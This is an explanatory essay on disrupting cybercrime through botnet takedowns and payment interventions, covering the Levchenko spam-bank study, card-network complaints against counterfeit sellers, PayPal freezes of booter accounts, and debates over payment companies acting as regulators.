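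Defenders can also find a botnet's backup plan in advance by testing its malware. The researchers ran each sample in a controlled environment and made its control servers appear offline. If the sample tried a few new addresses and then stopped, it had a fixed backup list. If it kept finding more the longer it ran, it was generating names or contacting other infected machines. On 595 samples whose behavior the researchers already knew, this test identified the backup plan correctly 97% of the time. They also examined 45 botnets active at the time and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 by seizing domains alone.

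### Bystanders and private takedowns

The danger to bystanders became plain in June 2014, when Microsoft took over more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company. No-IP gives customers a hostname that keeps pointing to their computer when its IP address changes. People use it to reach home cameras and small servers, but criminals were also using it to control machines infected with the Bladabindi and Jenxcus malware families.

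A federal court granted Microsoft's request before No-IP knew about it. Microsoft meant to block the criminals' hostnames and keep the rest working, but legitimate customers lost service too. No-IP said that millions of users were affected and that it would have removed the malicious hostnames itself if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days, and settled with No-IP in July.

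Supporters of private takedowns can point out that Rustock's control servers stayed up for months while complaints went to the companies that hosted them. Microsoft had the money and technical knowledge to act. A civil suit also let it proceed against unidentified operators, and a judge had to approve the seizures first.

But the judge hears only one side at that stage. Some secrecy is unavoidable because operators who learned of the case could move their servers, but it also keeps hosting companies and their other customers from objecting in time. Mark Rasch, a former US computer crime prosecutor, told Krebs that a hard drive may hold information unrelated to the case and that courts should not treat it as mere equipment. He wanted a separate legal procedure for botnets, with privacy protections.

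These objections apply more strongly to the No-IP operation than to the Rustock one. Microsoft had identified Rustock's servers one by one, whereas No-IP was a shared service with many legitimate customers. No-IP could also remove individual names itself, so a request to the company might have achieved much of the same result with far less disruption to others.

### Takedowns since 2021

Seizing servers does not stop operators from building new ones. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined three malware operations that police and companies had targeted in late 2015, and found that the operations responded by moving elsewhere or carrying on in defiance. It also summarizes earlier research by Edwards and colleagues on spam from individual internet providers, which found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but that the effects tended to last longest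 when the takedown included a seizure.

Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware, stayed down for longer than that. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its control servers and used them to send the infected machines an update that removed Emotet in April. Emotet returned in November, about ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on computers that TrickBot had already infected.

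Lumma Stealer came back much sooner. It is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other data from infected computers, and criminals rent it to receive what it steals. A rental business like this can recover without regaining its old machines, because its customers can infect new ones. In May 2025 Microsoft obtained a court order in Georgia and took down or blocked about 2,300 domains, while the US Justice Department seized Lumma's central command system. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before.

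Lumma's main developer confirmed the loss of the domains and said that the data on its servers was gone. But according to the developer's statement in SecurityWeek, one important machine was in a country where the authorities could not seize it. Hundreds of new control addresses appeared within weeks. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of targeted accounts rose again between June and July, as Lumma's distributors moved to less visible channels.

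Later in 2025, someone published personal details of Lumma's alleged core members, and Lumma activity fell again. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* reports that it began to recover in the week of October 20. By November, a rival, Vidar, had become the most widely used infostealer in SpyCloud's data.

Operation Endgame, a joint effort by police forces and companies, has tried to make such recoveries harder by striking repeatedly. Since 2024 it has targeted the tools that ransomware groups and other criminals use to get into computers. In May 2025 it took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued 20 international arrest warrants, according to Riehle (2025). The banking malware DanaBot, one of the targets, returned after six months. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation*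 (2025) found that DanaBot's new control servers used Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

The June 2026 round targeted StealC, SocGholish and Amadey, a program that often installed StealC. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) gives a total of 326 servers and 142 domains. A flaw in StealC's control panel let police get into its servers. Against StealC and Amadey, Microsoft used court orders, domain seizures, new registrations and notices to hosting companies. The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026) reports that this closed all 200 control domains and addresses Microsoft had identified and cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers.

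In SpyCloud's data, new StealC infections fell 58% after the takedown, from an average of 389 a day to 162. Infections by Vidar, Lumma and two other rivals stayed near or above their earlier levels, so a general slump in the market cannot explain the fall. SpyCloud contributes to Operation Endgame and is not neutral, but it claimed only a modest benefit of about 900 infections prevented by July 5.

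The benefit was small partly because StealC's activity had already fallen by more than 90% since January. SpyCloud suggests that customers had switched to newer programs, or had left because researchers had published security flaws in StealC's control panel. SpyCloud also found no overall fall in stolen passwords, since criminals could get them through other infostealers.

StealC's operators had rebuilt their network by November, less than five months after the June seizures. Police then dismantled another 102 of its servers. Martin (2026) reports in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that the German authorities traced the new network to Virtualine, the bulletproof host whose main domain the FBI had seized in October. In the same week, police took down 120 servers used by CastleRAT, malware that gives criminals remote control of a computer.

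They also took 14 servers and 218 domains from Gootloader, which had spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites, and cleaned 681 of those sites. The US Justice Department links Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims and about $28.8 million in losses since 2018 (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

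Carsten Meywirth, who heads the cybercrime department of Germany's federal police, argued that criminals who rebuild after a takedown leave new leads for investigators. The discovery of StealC's second network supports this. But the police announced no arrests or criminal charges in November, so StealC's operators remained free to try again.

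## Tracing spam sales to a few banks

A spam business whose servers are seized still has its bank accounts, so it can pay for new machines. Levchenko and colleagues looked for those accounts by buying goods from spam-advertised shops and tracing the payments.

### What a card payment reveals

Five parties take part in a Visa or Mastercard payment. The cardholder buys something from the merchant. The cardholder's card comes from the issuing bank, and the merchant's account is at the acquiring bank. The card network, Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks. (A handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, counts only four parties, because it treats the network as an umbrella organization: OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014).)

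*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes two steps in a card payment. In the first, authorization, the merchant sends the card number and the price to its acquiring bank, which forwards the request through the card network to the issuing bank. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside. In the second, settlement, the issuing bank transfers the money to the acquiring bank, often about a day later. If the merchant never asks for settlement, the hold expires and the cardholder keeps the money.

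The authorization request includes the acquiring bank's identification number, the bank's country, and a code for the merchant's line of business, such as 5912 for drugstores. Ordinary customers see only a short description on their card statement. A researcher who has an arrangement with the issuing bank can get the full record, and so can link a shop to its acquiring bank with a single purchase.

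That bank may know little about the shop, because banks often have outside sales companies recruit merchants. A dishonest sales company can register shell companies and run other sellers' payments through accounts in those companies' names. The OCC uses the term "Rent-a-BIN" for an arrangement in which the acquiring bank lets a sales company settle payments under the bank's number for a fee.

The acquiring bank remains liable in all these cases. If a customer disputes a charge and the merchant has vanished, the bank has to cover it. Many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies altogether, and those that accept them charge more. A high-risk seller might pay 10% or more of its sales, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. High-risk sellers also face a holdback, in which the payment provider keeps part of their revenue, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days, to cover refunds and fines.

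### From a billion links to 76 payment records

Between August 1 and October 31, 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected 968,918,303 links from spam. Some came from anti-spam companies and other partners, and the rest from copies of botnet software that the researchers ran themselves. The links led to 17.8 million domains, but most were junk. Rustock had been advertising millions of meaningless domain names to clog spam filters' blacklists. The researchers visited about 3.5 million domains, which accounted for 98% of the links.

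They used automated copies of the Firefox browser, which opened each link as a customer would, followed any redirects and saved the final page. Another program recorded each domain's name servers and web servers. The browsers tried nearly 15 million links and retrieved a usable page from more than 6 million.

Next, the researchers worked out which shops belonged to the same business. A program cut the code of each page into short pieces and grouped pages whose pieces largely matched. The researchers used brand names such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft to identify the groups selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and software. They then wrote patterns to recognize the page designs of particular affiliate programs. They found 45 programs and store brands, which used 69,002 domains and accounted for 38% of all links.

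The researchers then bought replica goods, non-prescription health products, and software they already had a license for. They placed each order with a different prepaid Visa card, from an internet address near the delivery address, because the shops' fraud checks compared the two. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 were authorized and 56 settled, and 49 orders arrived. Almost half of the failures were at ZedCash, a program selling herbal remedies, pharmaceuticals and replicas, which may have become suspicious of so many orders. No program received more than $277.

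An authorized payment identified the bank even if it never settled, so the team had 76 usable records. They counted 13 acquiring banks, although their table lists 14. Purchases from different shops in the same program went to the same bank, with two exceptions, so a few purchases could represent all of a program's domains.

The study measured each bank's importance by the amount of spam advertising the programs it served. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan served programs that accounted for over 60% of the spam. Adding a bank in St. Kitts and Nevis and the Latvian bank DnB Nord brought the total to more than 95%. Almost all of Azerigazbank's share came from three programs, RX-Promotion, Pharmacy Express and GlavMed, which together accounted for 59% of the spam.

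### Banks compared with registrars and web hosts

The researchers also calculated how much of the spam would no longer lead to a working shop if the largest registrars or hosting companies acted against the shops. Registrars and hosting companies both looked like promising targets on concentration alone.

| | Registrars | Web hosts | Acquiring banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier's share | Almost 40% | Just over 10% | Over 60% |
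| Alternatives | About 900 accredited registrars | Thousands of companies, plus hacked computers | Thousands of banks, but few willing |
| Cost of a replacement | Often under $1 per domain | From $30 a month | Setup fees and a new holdback |
| Time to replace | Minutes | Available on demand | Days or weeks |

By another measure, hosting looked even more concentrated, with more than 80% of the spam leading to sites on 100 IP addresses. But this measure only reflects the machines the spammers were using at the time. A program has little reason to spread its sites around unless someone interferes, so it may put them all with one cheap, tolerant company even when hundreds of others would take them.

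Spammers had plenty of such alternatives. More than 450 networks hosted web servers for only one of the programs, and half of the programs used no more than 8% of the registrars and networks in the data. They could also relay their sites through hacked computers, which they could buy cheaply by the thousand.

Spammers had already lost one cheap source of domains when China changed its domain rules. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain cost one yuan (about 12 to 15 US cents at the time), and spammers bought them in large numbers. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, by Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, reports that spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost immediately. They kept advertising .cn domains for another six weeks, probably because they had a stockpile,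 and then switched to Russian .ru domains within about a week. The total volume of spam did not change.

A bank account is much harder to replace than a domain, partly because of the holdback. If a program has sales of $1 million a month and its bank keeps 10% for 90 to 180 days, the bank holds roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at any time. The program can lose all of that money if the bank closes the account after a complaint of criminal conduct, and arranging a new account takes weeks.

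Whether willing banks were scarce is less certain. The world has thousands of banks, and the programs might have used the same three for convenience, just as Srizbi's operators had put all their servers at McColo. A snapshot of the banks in use can't rule that out.

### Four months later

Levchenko and colleagues got better evidence from further purchases they made over the four months after the main study. Many programs were still using the same bank. Others had moved, mostly in January or February 2011, but nearly always to a bank already on the researchers' list. EvaPharmacy, for example, had moved from DnB Nord to B&N Bank in Russia, which had previously handled payments for a software seller.

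The only new bank was Bank Standard, also Azerbaijani. It took over RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Pharmacy Express, the three programs that had made Azerigazbank so important. The programs would probably have spread across more banks if many had been willing to take them. All three seem to have moved on or around January 25, so a defender who had spent January persuading Azerigazbank to act would have found most of its spam business gone.

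McCoy and colleagues suspected that the three programs used the same payment provider, which would explain why they moved together. If so, that provider may have been a more important supplier than either bank. The purchases show that the programs changed banks, but not how long the change took to arrange or whether they lost any sales in the process.

One failed order also suggested that some sellers kept accounts in reserve. When a payment to the program DrugRevenue failed for insufficient funds, the payment system promptly retried it through two other banks that were already on the list.

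### What the 95% figure measures

The figure was soon misreported. CircleID's *A True Final Ultimate Solution to the Spam Problem?* repeated a report that three companies handled 95% of card transactions for drugs and herbal remedies. Levchenko and colleagues had weighted the banks by the volume of spam, not by the number of transactions. They made a similar mistake on their own project page, where they described Azerigazbank's 60% as a share of their purchases.

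The distinction matters because some programs earned far more than others from the same amount of spam. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues estimated the programs' sales from their order numbers. Many shops number their orders in sequence, so if a researcher places two orders a day apart, the gap between the numbers shows how many other people ordered in between. The team found about 887 orders a day at EvaPharmacy. RX-Promotion's numbers went up by two with each order, so a daily rise of 455 meant about 227 orders. The researchers then multiplied the number of orders by an average price, which they estimated from the shops' price lists and the popularity of each product.

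EvaPharmacy, with 8.7% of the spam, took in an estimated $2.4 million a month. RX-Promotion had 24.9% of the spam and took in about $400,000. If each program's revenue is assigned to the main bank that handled its test purchases in 2010, the order of the banks reverses:

| Bank | Programs with revenue estimates | Share of spam | Estimated monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank | RX-Promotion, Pharmacy Express, GlavMed | 58.7% | $1.9 million |
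| DnB Nord | EvaPharmacy, Online Pharmacy | 13.9% | $2.7 million |
| Latvia Savings | EuroSoft, Royal Software, SoftSales | 1.3% | $3.9 million |

These three banks would have handled about $8.5 million of the $9.8 million a month that the ten programs in the revenue study took in, so revenue was concentrated too. But a defender who chose banks by spam volume would have left out Latvia Savings, which handled the most money. The table omits the bank in St. Kitts because its main customer, ZedCash, used several sets of order numbers, which made its sales hard to estimate.

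The revenue figures are rough. They date from early 2011, when some programs had already changed banks. They include orders that a bank later declined and orders from customers who found a shop through a search engine. The RX-Promotion estimate of $57 per order is close to the figure of about $58 from leaked payment records. There was no similar check for the software sellers, so the largest number in the table is among the least certain.

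The 95% also covers only three kinds of product. The researchers left out pornography and gambling for institutional and procedural reasons, and phishing needs no merchant account. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because much of it sold no goods and spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Relying on Visa cards probably distorted the result less. McCoy and colleagues found that Mastercard accounts seemed harder for pharmacy programs to get, and that only a small minority had a working one at any given time. A more serious weakness is the assumption that each program used the same bank for all its domains. The test purchases mostly support this assumption, but they could not reveal a spare account kept for emergencies.

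### A blacklist for card issuers

Levchenko and colleagues considered two ways to use their findings. One was for defenders to press the acquiring banks to drop the sellers, but the researchers expected this to take longer than a seller would need to find another bank. The sales might also be legal where the bank was located. Many spammers argued that they met a real need in the West and that attempts to stop them were protectionism.

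The researchers preferred to act through the buyers' banks. American card issuers would refuse certain online payments, such as those for pharmaceuticals, to acquiring banks on a blacklist. Investigators would update the list by making test purchases. A seller might spend weeks opening an account at a new bank, which the next test purchase could expose. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on Schneier's *Spam as a Business* (2011) that issuers could act "many orders of magnitude more quickly" than sellers could find new banks.

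American card issuers alone could seriously damage EvaPharmacy. Kanich and colleagues obtained five days of records from a hacked server that supplied images to EvaPharmacy's shops. In those records, visitors from the United States added 76% of the items placed in shopping carts. Other programs may have had a different mix of customers.

The sellers' category codes would make their payments easier to pick out. In *Click Trajectories*, all the software purchases had the code for software stores, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the code for drugstores. Visa's heavy fines for miscoding may explain why most of the codes were accurate. But if issuers refused drugstore payments, sellers would have a much stronger reason to lie about their business. Greenline, a pharmacy program that used an American bank, already posed as an electronics store, and ZedCash used a vague code for direct marketing.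 Blocking every payment to a listed bank would defeat this tactic but would also hurt the bank's honest merchants.

The researchers pointed to online gambling as a precedent. Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act in 2006, and the Treasury and Federal Reserve issued the detailed rules in *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008). According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, card issuers, acquiring banks, processors and network operators must have procedures to identify and block payments for unlawful online gambling. The current regulation, on the government's eCFR website, allows transaction and merchant codes as one way to do this.

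Gambling payments are easier to identify because they have their own code. The drugstore code also covers lawful pharmacies, so issuers would need the list of banks as well. The gambling law, as published on GovInfo, requires regulators to exempt payments that are impractical to identify and to make sure that companies do not block the kinds of gambling the law permits. A spam blacklist would need similar safeguards to protect legitimate pharmacies that shared a bank with a spammer.

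Levchenko and colleagues expected significant political difficulties. They saw a legal basis for refusing payments for regulated pharmaceuticals, counterfeit brands and pirated software, but herbal products were harder because they were largely unregulated. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* also raised concerns about civil liberties. A bank that refuses a payment has decided that the seller is a criminal, usually without a court having considered the case.

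Savage said that the researchers could not yet tell whether issuers had the right incentives to take part. The acquiring bank pays when a merchant disappears, and an issuer might see few complaints from its own customers because most of the test orders that settled did arrive.

Critics also predicted that spammers would switch payment companies just as they rebuilt botnets. Microsoft's *Solving the spam problem* argued in response that there were millions of computers to infect but far fewer companies that could process card payments. The comparison is fair, but a blacklist would work only while investigators could keep making test purchases. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how dishonest payment processors later learned to block these purchases. They combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared lists of suspicious buyers, so that real customers could pay while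 investigators' orders failed.

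## Closing the merchant accounts

Visa and Mastercard already barred acquiring banks from supporting illegal sales, so a company whose products a shop was counterfeiting could ask the card network to enforce the rule. In late 2010, brand owners began doing this in an organized way instead of waiting for card issuers to build a blacklist. McCoy and colleagues were still placing test orders with the same kinds of shops, so they could see what happened to the merchant accounts.

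### From test purchase to closed account

A complaint goes through four steps:

1. The brand owner, or an investigator it hires, orders a counterfeit product from the shop.
2. The brand owner sends the evidence to the card network, which uses the payment record to find the acquiring bank and the merchant account.
3. The network tells the bank to stop the sales. A bank that fails to do so faces fines that rise with each further violation, and it can eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts.
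4. The bank closes the account and may use the seller's holdback to cover the fines.

The card network can put pressure on a bank anywhere, because no bank can handle card payments without the network's permission. So the brand owner does not have to find the seller or win a case in the seller's country.

Visa made the threat more serious in June 2011. It classified pharmacies as high-risk merchants, raised its fines, and required any bank that signed up new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity capital. From December, payment companies and sales agents that dealt with such sellers had to register.

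A trade association, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, set up a shared portal for complaints, now called RogueBlock. *Cut the Purse Strings* (Horsley, 2018) explains that before the payment company acts, the coalition makes a test purchase, checks with a US government center that it will not disturb an existing investigation, and looks for other accounts belonging to the same seller. By 2018 the coalition claimed that RogueBlock had closed 5,000 merchant accounts, affecting more than 200,000 websites, or about 40 per account. Closing one account could therefore do as much as seizing dozens of domains, but these totals do not show how many of the sellers opened another account.

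### What the seller loses

A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars. The seller can lose far more, mostly through the holdback that its bank can keep.

For example, a seller with card sales of $1 million a month and a 10% holdback kept for six months has $600,000 at risk ($1,000,000 × 10% × 6). If it keeps 16% of its revenue as profit, as the owners of RX-Promotion did for part of 2010, the $600,000 equals almost four months' profit.

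But the holdback takes six months to build up. If the bank closes the account after two months, the seller loses only $200,000. A seller that lost every account before the bank released any money would forfeit 10% of all its sales, which would still leave it a profit of 6%. Holdbacks would therefore put this seller out of business only if it also lost sales while it looked for a new bank, or paid heavily for the new account.

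Sellers dealt with this risk in different ways. The pharmacy program Mailien used one account at a time, which kept its costs down but left it unable to take cards whenever it had to switch. RxCash had at least two accounts open at the same bank. 33Drugs spread its payments over four banks, so it could keep taking payments if it lost one. The extra accounts cost money and took time to arrange.

### What happened after complaints

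Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues tried to place 676 orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 programs selling counterfeit software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints against more than 25 programs, most or all of them from November 2011 onward.

Repeated complaints led PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy program, to change banks. In November 2011 it had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. A brand owner complained about both, and within two months neither was in use. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank, but after another round of complaints it lost those too and moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

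PharmCash's first two accounts lasted unusually long. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

To find out what sellers did next, the researchers took each account that had fallen out of use and looked at their next purchase from the same program:

| Result of the next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
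| Different bank, through an account already seen | 20 (11%) | 13 (27%) |
| Different bank, through a new account | 64 (35%) | 20 (42%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

The clearest difference is that sellers changed banks more often after a complaint. The next purchase went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% when there had been no complaint. With this many accounts, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Sellers were also more likely to fall back on an account the researchers had seen before, which suggests that many kept one in reserve.

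Complaints made much less difference to whether a program could take cards at all. The overall failure rate rose only from 18% to 21%, and this small change combines two opposite ones:

| No further purchase succeeded | No complaint | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Software programs | 8 of 44 (18%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Pharmacy programs | 26 of 141 (18%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

The numbers after complaints are so small that if three of the six software failures had been successes, the rate would have been 19%, about the same as without complaints. The lower rate for pharmacies does not show that complaints helped them, because brand owners chose their own targets and may have gone after larger programs that had other accounts ready.

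A failed purchase also does not prove that a program had lost its bank, because some programs had learned to recognize test buyers and may have turned the researchers away while still selling to other customers.

### Why software sellers closed and pharmacies did not

The main evidence that complaints shut down the software trade is what the sellers wrote. Until November 2011, 13 programs selling counterfeit software took payments through four banks, probably because they shared a payment processor. A large software manufacturer then began complaining about all the programs. OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. On a Russian-speaking forum, one participant wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the sellers' term for counterfeit software. A week later, someone posted that every program had closed.

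That was an exaggeration, since the researchers could still buy from some of them. But those still selling now took payments through eleven banks that had not handled software before, and three of the original four banks had disappeared from the data. One of those three, Latvijas Krajbanka, was hit by a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time, so the manufacturer did not cause all of the disruption.

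McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because the manufacturer targeted every program and then each new account the programs opened. A bank or processor that accepted one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost immediately. Even companies that specialized in high-risk merchants had little reason to take them, because the fees from a few weeks of sales would not cover the fines.

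Scattered complaints do not have this effect. A bank that serves ten pharmacies and receives a complaint about one can close that account and keep the other nine. The pharmacy it drops can truthfully tell the next bank that many similar sellers operate without trouble.

The pharmacy business was larger, more profitable and better organized than the software business, and no one pursued all of it. Pharmacy affiliates still felt the pressure, and in March 2012 one complained that most programs had many declined and canceled orders. But the programs kept finding new banks. After DnB Nord dropped its spam customers in February 2011 and Azerigazbank became much less active, pharmacies moved to banks in Mauritius, Georgia and China.

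There were never many willing banks at one time, but these moves show that new ones appeared when old ones withdrew. Pharmacy payments went through 25 banks, though most went through twelve, and some of the others handled only an order or two before the arrangement ended. The trade became highly concentrated again, but in a different country. According to a later US government plan that Horsley cites, three Chinese banks held 90% of the accounts used by counterfeit-goods websites.

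### How sellers avoided complaints

Every complaint requires a test purchase, so sellers tried to screen out investigators. Fourteen pharmacy programs telephoned customers to confirm their orders, usually only for the first order. Some refused cards from particular issuing banks, so McCoy and colleagues had to find several issuers willing to supply them. The program 4RX stopped offering Visa to visitors from the United States but still offered it to visitors with European addresses. Other programs accepted orders only from existing customers.

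Screening also drove away real buyers. RxPayouts began asking new customers for photo identification in January 2012. One affiliate reported that new customers canceled as soon as they learned of the rule, and another said only about 10% of orders were going through. A program that sold only to existing customers could also lose a lot of revenue, though repeat orders could make up 30% of its sales.

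Only the brand owner could complain about a counterfeit, and some sellers took advantage of this rule. Two programs that sold counterfeit software dropped the complaining manufacturer's products but went on selling other companies' software. They kept their banks despite several complaints. Another manufacturer could have complained, but the campaign was not organized to arrange that. Pharmacies tried something similar by replacing Viagra with sildenafil citrate, its active ingredient, though many customers would not recognize the name.

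False merchant codes became common after Visa singled out pharmacies as high-risk. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried a correct code. In the last eight months of the study almost half had a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or grocery stores, and in the last two months nearly 70% did. False codes would also have got payments past card issuers that refused drugstore purchases.

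Some programs ran their payments through someone else's business. One program that sold software used the merchant account of a car rental agency in Spain, and two pharmacy programs sent their payments through an online wallet company. These arrangements were fragile because they broke the network's rules whatever was being sold. The bank could close the account as soon as it found out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

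Other programs gave up on cards and tried Western Union, electronic checks, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. The software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin reportedly had little success, because their customers were ordinary shoppers who could buy from another site that still took cards. One large pharmacy had received more than 95% of its revenue through card networks.

Closing merchant accounts is less useful against sellers who don't need one. Horsley considered using the method against the illegal wildlife trade but doubted it would work, because many traders seemed to take payment through mobile wallets or ordinary bank accounts, which are easier to replace.

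### PayPal and the DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as "booters" sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $300 a month. Police have taken down many booters, and in *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) tested whether a payment company could also hurt the business.

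Most booters were too small for a merchant account of their own. According to leaked records, one booter, Asylum Stresser, earned an average of $2,079 a month. The researchers put the upfront capital, fees and possible fines for a high-risk merchant account at $25,000 to $50,000, which is one to two years of Asylum's revenue. Asylum used PayPal instead, which brought in 99.4% of its income.

Customers also preferred PayPal. About 15% of registered users bought a subscription at Asylum and 23% at another booter, both of which took PayPal. At Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, less than 2% did. Its operators had attracted wide publicity by attacking the PlayStation and Xbox networks, so many people who registered may only have been curious. Still, in 42 of its 225 support requests, users said they wanted to pay with PayPal.

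For about six weeks in the spring of 2014, Karami and colleagues recorded which PayPal accounts the booters were using. They then started reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them, along with others it found itself. The operators could not withdraw money from a frozen account. The study followed 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal for at least half of the first period:

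| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of a PayPal account | 7.8 days | 3.1 days |
| Share of the time that PayPal was unavailable | 20% | 63% |

The share of booters that were running and able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about 50% within two days. It later dropped to around 10% and then varied between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. One left a message on its front page blaming PayPal for forcing its owners to pay for servers with their own money.

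The study had no comparison group of booters that PayPal left alone, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. It also did not measure whether the number of attacks fell. But the change in PayPal payments was sudden and began when the reporting did, so there is little doubt that the reporting caused it.

PayPal held the accounts itself, so it could freeze one directly, whereas the card networks had to persuade a bank to act. It still needed a steady supply of information, which the booters made harder to collect. Some sent customers through an intermediate website so that PayPal could not see where they had come from. Others required customers to open a support ticket before they could pay, which defeated the researchers' automatic monitoring but also put off people who wanted to subscribe at once. One booter used 22 accounts after the reporting started and avoided long interruptions,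 but the researchers kept finding its new accounts.

Most of the surviving booters added other ways to pay, such as Bitcoin. Karami and colleagues inferred that these brought in fewer customers than PayPal, since many operators kept opening new PayPal accounts they expected to lose.

### Payment companies as regulators

The main objection to this approach is that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal can close a seller's accounts in any country without a trial, even if the seller has broken no law. Few other companies can take their place, so losing access to them would hurt an innocent customer as well as a criminal.

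#### WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

Critics often cite WikiLeaks, a group that publishes secret documents. In December 2010, soon after it began releasing US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and several other companies stopped handling donations to it. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime. PayPal said WikiLeaks had broken its rule against encouraging illegal activity. WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue.

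In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled against one part of the blockade, ordering Valitor, a payment processor, to reopen the account of a company that had collected donations for WikiLeaks. The ruling shows that a customer can sometimes challenge a closure, but it came more than two years after the donations stopped. Valitor had also processed four of the test orders that McCoy and colleagues placed with pharmacies.

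Governments can also use payment companies to pressure businesses they do not want to prosecute. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. Payday lenders, which make small short-term loans at high interest, complained that regulators were pushing banks to drop even lenders that obeyed the law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had listed payday loans and firearms sales alongside Ponzi schemes as high-risk types of business. It withdrew the list in 2014, and by 2017 the Justice Department had ended the operation.

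Supporters of the operation argued that some banks had ignored obvious signs of fraud, such as many customers disputing withdrawals from their accounts. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle such a case. The problem was treating a whole type of business as suspect. It costs a bank much less to drop every payday lender than to identify the dishonest ones, especially if a regulator seems to disapprove of them all. A complaint based on a test purchase is narrower because it has to identify a particular shop and illegal sale.

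#### The dispute over adult games

In 2025, Collective Shout, a campaign group, wrote to payment companies about video games with sexual violence on two online stores, Steam and itch.io. 404 Media reported that Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" on July 15 and that itch.io removed all its adult games from search results on July 23. Both stores blamed their payment companies.

In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that it could not warn game makers because it had to protect its ability to take payments. The campaign had started with a single game, which itch.io had already banned in April. But anyone could publish on the site, which had more than two million pages, and itch.io did not trust the labels users gave their own games, so it hid all adult content while it checked. It also said that, as a small company, it had limited ability to push back. About a week later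 it began restoring free adult games while still negotiating over paid ones.

It was hard to establish who had made the decision. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied that the company had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said its network allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores payment processors and adult content* (2025) that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly but had spoken to payment processors and their banks. Valve said the processors then rejected its policy of selling any legal game, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

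Both versions could be true. A card network can set a broad rule, and a processor that fears a fine may apply it more strictly than the network would. The same pressure makes a bank close a counterfeiter's account. In this case, it left the stores with no one who accepted responsibility for the decision and could reverse it.

#### Pressure from both sides in 2026

The US government has since tried to limit such refusals. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", the refusal of financial services to customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The following March the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, warned Visa that denying service for political or religious reasons, or helping its member banks to do so, might break the law. The FTC argued that customers could not easily avoid the harm, partly because the payment networks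 were so dominant. It also sent letters to PayPal, Stripe and Mastercard.

In April two bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, adopted a rule that addresses the complaint about Operation Choke Point. According to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), they may no longer penalize a bank because a customer could damage its reputation. They also may not encourage a bank to close an account over the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but unpopular business. The rule took effect on June 9 (Goodwin, *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk*, 2026). It restricts the regulators, so it would not have stopped a payment processor from citing Mastercard's brand in its dispute with Valve.

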